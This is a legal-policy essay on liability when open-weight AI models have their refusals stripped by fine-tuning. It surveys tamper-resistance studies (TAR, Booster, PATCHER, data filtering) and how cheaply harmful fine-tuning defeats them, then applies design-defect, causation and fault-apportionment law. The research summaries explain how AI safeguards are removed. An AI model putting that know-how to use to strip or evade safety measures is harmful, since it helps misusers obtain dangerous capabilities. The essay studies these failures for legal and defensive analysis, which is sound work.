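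The best result in the study was on Qwen3-8B, where a tuned version of Booster cut the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The gains elsewhere were smaller. Booster reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model, and a version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on another. Under the full-strength attack, all these defended models still scored at least 0.82.

The Booster result would help the pupil more than P. But the weak attack differs slightly from what B did, because B's transcripts contained nothing harmful.

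The experiments with harmless data are closer to B's situation. The researchers fine-tuned the models on passages from a collection of books, which made them more harmful with little loss of ability. After this training, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. The CRL version averaged 0.26, a modest improvement that one would not have expected from the results for malicious attacks.

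These figures probably overstate the danger of ordinary fine-tuning on similar data, because the researchers kept the settings that did the most damage. A company like B would choose settings that made its tutor teach well. The damage also depends on the data, and book passages may do more or less damage than lesson transcripts.

Unlearning can be even more fragile. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated advanced unlearning methods.

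### Claimed and measured resistance

In their March 2026 review of the field, Casper and colleagues compared inventors' claims about their defenses with other researchers' findings. Papers introducing a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When outsiders tried to break the defenses, the most resistant ones the reviewers knew of lasted only around several hundred training steps. Models with longer-lasting defenses tended to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

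Part of this gap may come from the units, since one training step usually processes several examples. At eight examples per step, 8,000 examples would take only 1,000 steps. But units can't explain the whole gap, because defenses have also failed when outsiders made small changes to the inventors' own tests. Zloczower and colleagues describe earlier work on TAR and another defense, RepNoise, in which Xiangyu Qi and others found that changing details such as the random starting point, the training software or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

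Developers of new defenses also test older ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a new method, PATCHER, with three older ones and with ordinary safety training. After harmful fine-tuning of every weight in a small Qwen model, the version protected with TAR gave harmful answers to 72 to 97 percent of test requests, depending on the training data and the test. The version with ordinary safety training did so for 25 to 76 percent, so TAR appears to have increased harmful answers. Vaccine, a defense that trains a model to keep refusing while its internal calculations are disturbed, did no better than ordinary safety training in any of the nine comparisons.

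PATCHER's developers had an interest in making its rivals look weak, and a different team might have tuned TAR better. PATCHER itself did considerably better, but its rate of harmful answers still ranged from 16 to 71 percent. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports even stronger results for the new defense it introduces, with no loss of resistance after harmful fine-tuning in any of six combinations of model and dataset. Given the record of earlier defenses, a court should probably wait for someone else to try to break this defense before relying on it.

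Testing a model only as released reveals little about how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compares models trained with Vaccine, Booster and both. Before fine-tuning, all three refused every harmful request. Afterward, they refused 30, 50 and 20 percent respectively. The model trained with both refused least often, but an automated moderation tool rated its answers the safest, which is another reason to be careful about relying on a single measure.

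Developers rarely publish the results of harmful fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests before release. These tests also don't cover every way to misuse a model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that some defenses also fail without any fine-tuning.

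### Why the protection wears off

Zloczower and colleagues offer an explanation for most of these failures. They found that each of the fifteen defenses they surveyed anticipates only a limited range of attacks. Some assume that the weights or internal calculations will change only slightly. Others scramble the patterns a model uses for harmful text at the time of release, or train against a short simulated attack, as TAR does. The rest try to make a model lose general ability as it learns harmful behavior.

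In every case, the developer trains the protection into the weights before release, and nothing maintains it afterward. Each additional step of harmful fine-tuning can move the model further from the conditions the developer prepared for.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to four models and ran the same attack for 3,375 steps at three training speeds. They didn't adapt the attack to any defense. In all 72 runs on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, the rise began within the first third of training.

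On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest training speed, the defenses made almost no difference to the final scores. The six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model scored 0.528. The main scores in *TamperBench* are based on a different grader and different requests, so the 0.528 does not mean that the attack was weaker.

One defense, VAA, held up on one model, Zephyr. VAA gives extra training to the safety examples a model forgets most easily, and it kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the defended Zephyr answered only 43 percent of general questions correctly at release, compared with 66 percent for the undefended version. In some other runs, the attack also reduced the model's general ability. The VAA version of Qwen3-8B became more harmful, but its general score fell from 46 to 26 percent, which would make it much less useful to a criminal.

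An obvious response is that the developer could rehearse longer attacks. That is the idea behind PATCHER, and its results suggest that it helps. Its inventors also analyzed why. They compared the correction a developer makes after a rehearsal with the ideal correction for the real attack, and showed that for small training steps the relative error is at most about

η[aT + b(T − R)]

Here η is the step size, T is the number of steps in the real attack, and R, which is at most T, is the number in the rehearsal. The numbers a and b depend on the model and the data. Lengthening the rehearsal shrinks the second term, but the first still grows with the length of the real attack. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that any particular defense will fail. But it is consistent with the argument by Zloczower and colleagues that a developer can't defeat an attacker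 by training for longer, because the attacker chooses the length of the attack after seeing the released model.

Their experiment also has limits. They ran each combination only once, used a single harmful dataset, and tested only six of the fifteen defenses, not including TAR. They don't know whether the one success would have survived a longer attack.

### Retests of data filtering

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* seemed much more durable, since they substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. But two studies from October 2026 raise doubts about how much protection that provides.

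Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the team's published models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They changed the weights in a way that took little compute and left each model's answers the same but affected how quickly it learned. After the change, the filtered model learned the missing material about as well as the unfiltered one had. A similar change made the unfiltered model slower to train than the filtered one. The researchers concluded that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

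That conclusion seems stronger than the experiment supports. The runs lasted fewer than 300 steps and used one set of biology questions, while the original tests were much longer and used a large body of text. The result does show that a model's lack of knowledge and its speed of learning are separate properties, so a developer can't infer the second from the first.

In the other study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences instead of text. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well as before on others. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this took only about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, which gives some hope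 that filtering will protect larger models better.

The researchers also estimated that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures are for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to use it. This is consistent with the view of O'Brien's team, which had said that good training material would be a greater obstacle than computing. But with computing this cheap, filtering protects a subject only as long as the missing material is hard to find or assemble.

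Developers may be able to strengthen filtering with additional training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and also trained the model at regular intervals to get worse at predicting some of the removed text. The resulting model, with about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model on one measure, while a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The advantage grew with model size. But Glarou and Jaggi were testing their own method, and two million tokens is still a small amount of text. The paper also appeared in November 2026, five months after D released its model.

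## What a claimant would have to show about a tamper-resistant alternative

P and the pupil have to use this research to show that D should have released a different model. Twerski and Henderson found in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that, in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim reaches a jury only if the claimant offers plausible proof that a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the injury. They had led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third)*, so they were not neutral about whether courts had followed it.

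The Texas Legislature's *Design Defects* statute requires a claimant to prove that a safer design would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. The claimant must also prove that the design was economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control.

Two Texas lawsuits show how demanding this can be. In the Supreme Court of Texas' *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak* (2015), Walter Matak was working 40 feet up on a portable lift's platform when a coworker loosened the stabilizing legs to roll the lift. It tipped over and killed him. The jury put 55 percent of the responsibility on the manufacturer, but the court reversed. In the Fifth Circuit's *Casey v. Toyota Motor Engineering & Manufacturing North America* (2014), Dawna Casey died when her car rolled over and its side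 airbag deflated after about two seconds instead of six. Her family proposed a tougher airbag fabric as the alternative design and lost.

### Feasible when D released the model

Under *Genie*, a claimant need not build or test the alternative and must show only that it was "capable of being developed". This can still be hard to prove. In *Casey*, the family relied on a patent application for the fabric, but their expert admitted that nobody had tested it in a vehicle. The Fifth Circuit noted that use of the fabric by Toyota or another manufacturer would have been evidence of feasibility.

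By that standard, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is easy to defend. OpenAI did some filtering for gpt-oss, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developers of two released biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out viral data. Tamper-resistant training has no comparable record, since the published models that use it are mostly versions of small models such as Llama-3-8B.

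D would add that results may not carry over to a larger model. If D's model has 200 billion weights, a successful test on a model with 8 billion doesn't show that the method works, or is affordable, at 25 times the size. This objection may be weaker against filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that, among models with up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more as the models grew.

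DETER appeared too late for P to rely on it directly. But the Texas statute covers "reasonably achievable" scientific knowledge as well as existing knowledge, so P could argue that DETER was reasonably achievable earlier because its ingredients were already known. A court should be wary of this argument, because many inventions look achievable once someone has made them.

### Harder to remove than a likely misuser would accept

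A safer design has to reduce the risk but need not eliminate it. No developer could meet a stricter test, because enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make removing them "sufficiently onerous".

P's expert would therefore compare the cost of the computing, data and skill needed to remove a safeguard with what the people likely to attempt it would spend. Because altered copies spread, the relevant budget is that of the best-equipped person likely to share one. If that person would spend $2,000, a safeguard that costs $200 to remove achieves very little, while one that costs $20,000 to remove might achieve a lot.

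D's best precedent is the Supreme Court of Texas's rejection of a padlock. Matak's expert proposed chaining the handles that released the lift's legs and giving the key to the worker on the platform. The court thought the padlock would do little to prevent misuse, because the worker could throw the key down. The court could not imagine that people who ignored several plain warnings "would be stymied by the need for a key". D could make the same argument about any safeguard that A could remove in an afternoon. P would reply that the padlock failed because the people it was meant to restrain already had the key, whereas A would have to pay to get past a good safeguard.

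The size of D's model also matters. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This helps D because fewer actors are likely to misuse the model, but those who remain also have the resources to break stronger safeguards.

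### Still useful, and at a reasonable cost

Matak's lawyer suggested replacing two of the lift's four wheels with a block. Nobody could then have rolled the lift with a worker in the air, but users would have had to tilt a 1,000-pound machine every time they moved it. The court counted that against the proposed design. Under a New Jersey model jury instruction, the alternative must not impair the product's usefulness or make it too expensive to be reasonably marketable.

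For a model, the evidence would be scores on general tests and results from trials of lawful fine-tuning. The trials should include a subject close to the protected one, such as ordinary virology, where interference with lawful work is most likely. The TAR model in *TamperBench* would probably fail on this evidence, because it had lost more than half its score on a general test before anyone tampered with it.

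The claimant also needs to estimate the cost of the alternative. In *Casey*, the expert called the new fabric cost-effective because that was "the objective of their patent". The court wanted an estimate, and cited earlier cases in which claimants had offered a builder's figure of $400 or a range of $5 to $200 per unit. For filtering, P can cite O'Brien and colleagues, who measured it at 0.83 percent of training computation. If the computing used to pretrain D's model cost $50 million, filtering would cost $415,000, plus staff time and the value of any harmless documents lost.

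The figure depends on when D could have acted. If D had finished pretraining before *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, D would have had to spend most of the $50 million again to add the filter. P would then have to argue that a careful developer would have thought of filtering earlier, which is plausible for weapons material but harder to prove.

### No new danger of similar size

In *Genie*, the court quoted an official comment on the *Restatement* that rules out an alternative that would have introduced "other dangers of equal or greater magnitude". Another proposal in that case would have lowered the platform automatically if anyone released a leg. The court feared that the sudden movement could startle someone working with live wires or leave a worker hanging from the rafters.

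A safeguard can create dangers too. Removing information about dangerous viruses from a model may worsen its advice to a doctor with an unusual patient. Removing information about hacking would make it less useful to defenders, who use open-weight models to find weaknesses and respond to attacks. P's expert should test the safeguarded model on tasks like these, because in Texas the claimant has the burden of proof and D needs only to raise a credible concern.

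Meeting all these requirements may still not be enough. According to a note to New Jersey's instruction, a design is not automatically defective because another would have been better on balance. In *Genie*, the evidence of safer designs was weak but sufficient for a jury, but Matak's family lost because the lift was not unreasonably dangerous. The company had sold more than 100,000 lifts, the court knew of only three similar accidents, and the danger was obvious.

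D could not easily say the same, because people remove refusals all the time and neither P nor B could see the danger. The court contrasted Matak's case with that of Martinez, who was hurt when a 16-inch tire exploded as he mounted it on a 16.5-inch rim. He had thought the sizes matched, and the court had let the jury decide whether the tire's design was defective. B made a similar mistake when it assumed that its tutor would still refuse.

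### Research papers, prototypes and expert witnesses

Henley, a defense lawyer, points out in the column *DTCI* that claimants in design cases usually need an expert. Under the *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, federal judges first decide whether the expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about. They consider whether the expert can test the method and has done so, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, and whether the field accepts it. Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026) explain in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that under the amended federal rule, the party calling the expert must show that the method is more likely than not reliable.

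A published paper can be part of this evidence but will rarely be enough. In *Casey*, the Fifth Circuit said that even a single patent application can support an expert's opinion if the application and the expert's analysis together prove every element. The application in that case described dragging the fabric over gravel and concrete and dropping a 25-pound weight on it. None of the tests involved a vehicle or a rollover, and the expert had not calculated the forces in the accident. P would have the same problem with a paper that tested a different model against a different attack.

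Whether the expert must build a prototype depends on how well the underlying science predicts the result. Lexis Legal News' *Lack Of Tested Prototype Dooms Expert Testimony, 6th Circuit Holds* reports that an appeals court upheld the exclusion of two experts who had proposed a safer trailer design on behalf of a woman whose car went under a trailer. By contrast, the Illinois State Bar Association summarizes a ladder case in which the expert did not need a live test because his calculations relied on "centuries-old" mathematics. No such mathematics predicts how long a model's safeguards will last, so a court would probably expect an experiment.

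P's expert could test hardened refusals fairly easily, because D's weights are public. The expert would apply the proposed defense to D's own model and attack both versions as A did. For the pupil, the expert could fine-tune both versions on B's actual transcripts. Filtering is much harder to test, because the expert would have to pretrain D's model again. The expert could instead train pairs of small models, one with the filter and one without, and P's lawyers could demand D's training records and any trial runs it made.

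The expert should also choose the attacks and the grading method before seeing any results, because graders can disagree, as they did in *TamperBench*. New York courts use an older test, based mainly on whether specialists generally accept the expert's method. P could have difficulty meeting it while researchers still disagree about how to measure tamper resistance.

### Proving that D's model made the difference

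P must also prove but-for causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defect. P therefore has to show that the stranger used a copy of D's model, that the safer design would have kept the stranger from getting the answer, and that the answer contributed to the injury.

Identifying the model is easiest if the police find it on the stranger's computer. An expert can then compare its weights with D's, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Saved conversations or a record of a download from A's page would also help. If only the stranger's finished malware or letter survives, P may never learn which model wrote it. Hidden markers in the output are unreliable because anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can also remove them.

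D has no logs to fill the gap, which is why Ramakrishnan thinks the causation rule rewards the riskier form of release. He argues that negligence can offset this incentive but strict liability would not.

He also shows that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole category of deserving claimants. Most of his examples concern whether the defendant's mistake made any difference:

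- **Warnings.** Many courts presume that people would have followed a proper warning. The pupil could use this presumption to argue that B would have retested its tutor if D had told it to.
- **The expected kind of accident.** In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi dealt with acts that are wrongful because they make a particular kind of accident more likely. If that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the wrongful act caused it.
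- **A strong showing of fault.** In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court required full compensation, although nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

These decisions would help P argue that a better safeguard would have mattered, but they don't help P prove whose model the stranger used. The closest precedent on that issue is the litigation over DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that injured their daughters. The daughters could not tell which company had made the pills, so in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) the California Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers according to market share. That approach fits AI models poorly because the DES manufacturers sold essentially the same drug, whereas models differ in ability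 and safeguards, and download counts don't measure misuse.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be more useful. A father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. P could argue that D likewise chose a form of release that leaves no witness to how the model is used. Unlike the hotel, however, D broke no safety law by publishing its weights, so P will probably still need some evidence that the stranger used D's model, though a court may be lenient about the rest of the proof of causation.

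The pupil has no trouble with identification, because B knows which model it fine-tuned.

### If the stranger could have used another model

D next argues that if its model had kept refusing, the stranger would have switched to one that didn't. A court could consider this argument when deciding whether the design was defective, or only when deciding whether the defect caused P's injury.

The argument for considering at the defect stage whether misusers would switch elsewhere is that a precaution prevents little harm if it only moves the misuse. If enough misusers would switch, the result of the risk-utility comparison can reverse. Courts already consider how people would react to a safeguard, as the Texas court did when it rejected the padlock.

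On the other side, Section 2(b) of the *Restatement* concerns the risks of the defendant's own product, which do not include harm done with a competitor's model. According to Twerski and Henderson, courts compare a product with a safer version of the same type but do not judge a whole category by its total risks and benefits. D benefits from that distinction when P suggests that nobody should publish weights, so D would be inconsistent if it relied on the dangers of the whole category when P proposes a safer open-weight model.

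Every developer of a comparable model could also make this argument by pointing to the others, and none would ever have to improve. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar excuse in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, holding that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care.

A substitute can even help the claimant in Texas, where one of the *Genie* factors is whether a substitute product would meet the same need without being unsafe or unreasonably expensive. This factor concerns what lawful users could buy instead, so a competitor's more tamper-resistant model would count against D.

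Causation depends on what this particular stranger would have done. D would want evidence that a similarly capable model without refusals was available and that the stranger knew how to get it. P could reply that D's model actually supplied the answer, and that someone who shoots a man about to drink poison has still killed him. That reply is less convincing if the police find three other models with their refusals removed on the stranger's computer.

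The substitution argument seems to belong under causation, where it depends on evidence about a real person and does not excuse a whole industry. If a court does consider substitution at the defect stage, it should count only models that were available in June 2026 and could have been used to do the same harm.

### OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss

A developer can collect evidence of this kind before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked its own model, gpt-oss. The researchers assumed a skilled adversary with suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while maintaining its general ability. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking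 contests.

OpenAI compared the altered versions of gpt-oss with o3, its closed model, and also compared the biology version with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The biology version was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest, and the hacking version was no better than o3 at hacking. The biology version was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most of those tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the malicious training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached the "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

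A similar study would help D by providing evidence of care in a negligence claim and by supporting the substitution argument, since it would show what a misuser could already get elsewhere. It would have to use the models available in June 2026, because a comparison from August 2025 would be out of date. The study would also help P, because it would prove that D knew its model's refusals could be removed.

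A court would need to consider the gpt-oss study's weaknesses. The researchers did not fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated what someone could get by misusing them. They also had limited data and used simple tools, so they may have underestimated gpt-oss itself. Their tests covered biology and hacking, not fraud or the accidental weakening that hurt the pupil.

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. A series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the one before, could gradually make open-weight models dangerous. If courts accepted the availability of a similar model as a complete defense, every developer in that series could use it.

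### Three claims against D

P could propose hardened refusals or a filter for one dangerous subject, and the pupil could propose refusals that survive ordinary fine-tuning. The table compares these claims based on current evidence.

| | P: hardened refusals | P: filtering a dangerous subject | Pupil: refusals that survive ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record by June 2026 | Research models | Released models | Research models |
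| Resists the change that occurred | Poorly | Probably well | Sometimes |
| Keeps the model useful | Often not | Mostly | Depends on the method |
| Extra cost | Uncertain | Under 1% of training computation, if planned early | Uncertain |
| Identifying the model | Difficult | Difficult | Easy |
| Substitution | Serious problem | Depends on what other models know | Irrelevant |

The claim for hardened refusals is the weakest. In *TamperBench*, every defended model failed against at least one attack, and the stronger defenses tended to damage the model. D could fairly compare these defenses to the padlock. P would have a stronger claim if outsiders had tried and failed to break a newer method, but no such result was available when D released its model.

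Filtering is more promising because A removed the model's refusals but did not teach it any new science. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, so A's copy of a filtered model would probably not have refused the stranger but would have lacked the knowledge to answer. The doubts that Maiwald and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues raised are about people who retrain a model on the missing material. D could argue that A would have done that if necessary, but D would need some reason to think A had the material and expertise.

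P would have to define carefully the subject to be filtered. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. A filter for one laboratory technique might therefore fail, while a filter for all of virology would deprive lawful users of too much useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that the developer of a closed model could give the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. Similarly, D could have published the filtered weights and hosted the full model for approved researchers, which would have reduced the loss to lawful users.

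P would also have to explain why filtering seemed to do so little for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a similar model trained without this filtering. But OpenAI had only cut several biology datasets by about half, which is much less thorough than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

The pupil's claim is legally the easiest. Nobody was trying to defeat the refusals, the model is known, and the question of substituting another model doesn't arise. The difficulty is that no tamper-resistant design has been proven, since Booster's very good result in *TamperBench* came on only one model.

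Hossain and colleagues describe defenses that work during fine-tuning or repair the model afterward. They consider these suitable mainly for companies that control the fine-tuning, because the publisher of an open-weight model can't make anyone use them. A would certainly skip them, but B would have had no reason to. So the pupil could also argue that D should have published its fine-tuning software with such a defense switched on by default.

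On present evidence, P's filtering claim is the strongest of the three if the injury involved the filtered subject and P can show that the stranger used D's model. Only this claim relies on a design that developers have already used, at a known and modest cost, and that would probably have withstood the change that led to the injury. But the pupil's claim would be the easiest to strengthen, because an expert could fine-tune a protected copy of D's model on B's transcripts and ask it about the dangerous experiment. A clear refusal would supply most of the missing proof.

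## Dividing liability between developer and modifier

Suppose P wins because the court finds that D's design and A's removal of the refusals both contributed to the injury. The court then has to decide how much of the damages D owes. Because A has no money, P might recover everything from D under one state's rule and only a small part under another's. The choice of rule would make little difference to P if everyone responsible could pay.

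### Joint liability and separate shares

Under joint and several liability, the traditional American rule, a claimant can collect the whole judgment from any defendant responsible for the injury. The rule is easiest to justify when the harm is indivisible. According to Schachtman Law, a legal blog, if several wrongs cause a single harm and the court can't reasonably determine each one's share, each wrongdoer is liable for all of it.

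Injuries from modified models usually fit that description. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, because nobody can easily separate what each contributor added. An expert could show that A's copy answers a request that D's version refuses, but that answer would still depend on both D's pretraining and A's changes.

Most states now use some form of comparative fault, under which jurors assign a percentage of responsibility to each person who contributed to the injury, including the claimant. Jurors can weigh how blameworthy each person was, so they don't have to determine which part of the injury each one caused. Many states combine these percentages with several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. According to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020), a chart of state laws, Florida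 applies several liability to product claims as well as negligence, while the District of Columbia keeps joint and several liability. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole judgment only if it bears more than half of the responsibility.

California's Proposition 51, a 1986 measure described in Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits*, makes each defendant liable for only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills.

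### When the other wrongdoer acted on purpose

Several liability can leave a crime victim with little compensation. In the Indiana Supreme Court case *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, Joseph Pryor murdered motel guest James Santelli during a robbery. The motel's owner had hired Pryor about a month earlier without asking about his criminal history, and had let him keep a working master keycard when he quit after two days. The jury set damages at $2.07 million and assigned 97 percent of the fault to Pryor, 2 percent to the owner and 1 percent to Santelli, so the owner owed $41,400. The trial judge thought these percentages went against the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on them, and the Supreme Court upheld that order.

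Santelli's estate also wanted the owner to pay Pryor's share. An intermediate court had agreed, relying on Section 14 of the *Restatement*'s volume on apportionment. Under that section, quoted in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2012), someone liable for failing to protect a person from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" also owes the intentional wrongdoer's share. On the jury's figures, the owner would have owed 99 percent of the damages, or $2,049,300.

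The Indiana Supreme Court rejected Section 14 in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2013). Indiana's statute requires jurors to count intentional acts as fault and doesn't let one wrongdoer recover money from another. The court thought it would be incongruous to make the owner pay for the murder with no right to recover from the murderer. It also listed states, including Florida and Kansas, that don't let careless defendants reduce their share by pointing to a crime they should have prevented.

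The Tennessee Supreme Court took that side in *Limbaugh v. Coffee Medical Center* (2001). A nursing assistant assaulted a 90-year-old resident 18 days after hurting a visitor, and the nursing home had done nothing in between. The trial court ordered the home to pay $40,000 and the assistant $25,000, but the Supreme Court made each liable for the full amount. It reasoned that carelessness and deliberate harm are different in kind, and that a smaller share would weaken the home's incentive to protect residents. A later statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Tennessee Code § 29-11-107*, makes several liability the default and has no exception for foreseeable crimes, so it is doubtful how much of the ruling survives.

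In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), the Utah Supreme Court held that jurors must divide fault between an employee who had sexually assaulted a child and his employer. The court accepted that this might weaken an employer's incentive to take care, but pointed out that jurors can still put most of the blame on the careless party. It cited one case in which jurors assigned 80 percent of the fault to a bar and 20 percent to the attacker, and another in which they assigned 20 percent to the bar and 75 percent to the attacker. The court also noted that Utah already divides fault with reckless wrongdoers, and that it would be hard to justify excluding intentional ones.

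Because these percentages are unpredictable, D could raise its substitution argument again. An Indiana court upheld the 80 percent verdict partly because the attackers would have had no opportunity without the bar's carelessness. D could reply that A could have stripped the safeguards from plenty of other models, so D's share should be small even if its design was defective.

The rules on deliberate wrongs also apply less clearly to A than to Pryor. A meant to remove the refusals but may not have meant to hurt anyone. If so, A was probably reckless or negligent toward P, not an intentional wrongdoer. The stranger clearly intended harm. A court applying Section 14 might therefore make D responsible for the stranger's share but not for A's.

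D's broader objection would be that Section 14 suits motels and nursing homes, which have taken responsibility for particular people, better than a developer that has never dealt with P. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) criticize the *Restatement (Third)* for reducing questions about whether a distant wrongdoer is responsible at all to questions about percentages. Their concern seems especially serious when a court also applies Section 14. Jurors might assign D 5 percent of the responsibility because they think it barely responsible, and D would then have to pay the criminal's share as well.

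Some legislatures have passed laws that favor D's position. In 2025, Georgia changed its law on lawsuits against property owners over crimes committed by others. Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025) reports that the law now presumes the person who caused the injury is mostly at fault. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes*, the judge must order a new trial if jurors don't assign the criminal a reasonable share of the fault. The law doesn't cover developers, but D could cite it as evidence of a policy trend.

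### What D pays on a $10 million judgment

Suppose P's damages are $10 million, with $6 million for economic losses and $4 million for pain and other non-economic harm. Suppose also, for now, that jurors leave the stranger out and put 80 percent of the fault on A and 20 percent on D. A pays nothing, so P receives only what D pays.

| Rule | D pays |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $10m |
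| Several liability | $2m |
| Joint liability only for a defendant more than 50 percent responsible | $2m |
| Joint liability for economic losses only | $6.8m |
| Several liability, with Section 14 | $10m if A's act counts as an intentional wrong against P, otherwise $2m |

The $6.8 million is all of the economic loss plus 20 percent of the $4 million.

If jurors include the stranger and assign 50 percent to the stranger, 40 percent to A and 10 percent to D, D pays $1 million under several liability and still $10 million under joint and several liability. Under Section 14, D would owe $6 million for its own share and the stranger's, plus A's share if A was also an intentional wrongdoer.

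### Recovering the money from a modifier

A defendant that has paid more than its share can often recover the excess from the other defendants, which is called contribution. If D pays P the full $10 million, it can claim $8 million from A, but A can't pay that either.

Contribution would be more useful to D in the pupil's case. Suppose the pupil wins $1 million in a state with joint and several liability, and jurors put 60 percent of the fault on B and 40 percent on D. The pupil can collect the full $1 million from D, which can then recover $600,000 from B.

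Indemnity transfers the whole loss. D's license could require modifiers to reimburse it for any claim involving a modified model. Williams and colleagues note that a contract between developers can include an indemnity in either one's favor. Such a clause might let D recover its own $400,000 from B too. But many courts require very clear wording before they make one business pay for another's negligence, and B can pay only as much as its assets and insurance allow.

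The clause can't reduce what P or the pupil recovers, because neither agreed to it. The Tennessee statute on FindLaw lets a contract allocate fault only "among the parties to the contract".

An indemnity clause might still make accidents like the pupil's less common. If B has to cover D's losses as well as its own, it has more reason to retest its tutor, but D has less reason to improve the refusals.

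### When the modifier becomes a manufacturer

Many states protect businesses that merely resell a product. *Tenn. Code § 29-28-106* bars product claims against sellers other than the manufacturer. Among other exceptions, a seller loses this protection if it substantially controlled the part of the design or testing that caused the harm, or if it altered the product and the alteration was a substantial factor in the harm. B retrained the model and chose how to test the tutor, so the statute would not protect it even if the court called B a seller.

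Whether B is classed as a manufacturer or a seller could still affect D. Tennessee keeps joint liability among manufacturers in strict liability cases, so if B is a manufacturer, the pupil could collect the full judgment from D even if jurors blamed B for most of the injury. To use the component-parts rule, D has to argue that B made a new product, but if that defense fails, D would be better off if B were only a seller.

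Not every change to the weights should make someone a manufacturer. People often store weights with fewer digits so that a model will run on a laptop, and this would rarely be a substantial factor in an injury. Fine-tuning that changes what the model will do for users is much closer to manufacturing. A's retraining fits that description, though product liability probably wouldn't apply if A had no commercial motive.

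### Sites that host or repost altered weights

The stranger may have found A's copy on a model hub, a website where people share weights. The hub didn't design or alter the model, and even if a court treated it as a commercial distributor, state law might exempt it from strict liability. *Selected Products Liability Issues*, an older Congressional Research Service survey of state laws, notes that some states have exempted sellers other than manufacturers. Tennessee's exemption doesn't apply when the claimant can't serve the manufacturer with a lawsuit. P could invoke that exception because A is anonymous, but the hub would reply that D made the original model and is easy to find.

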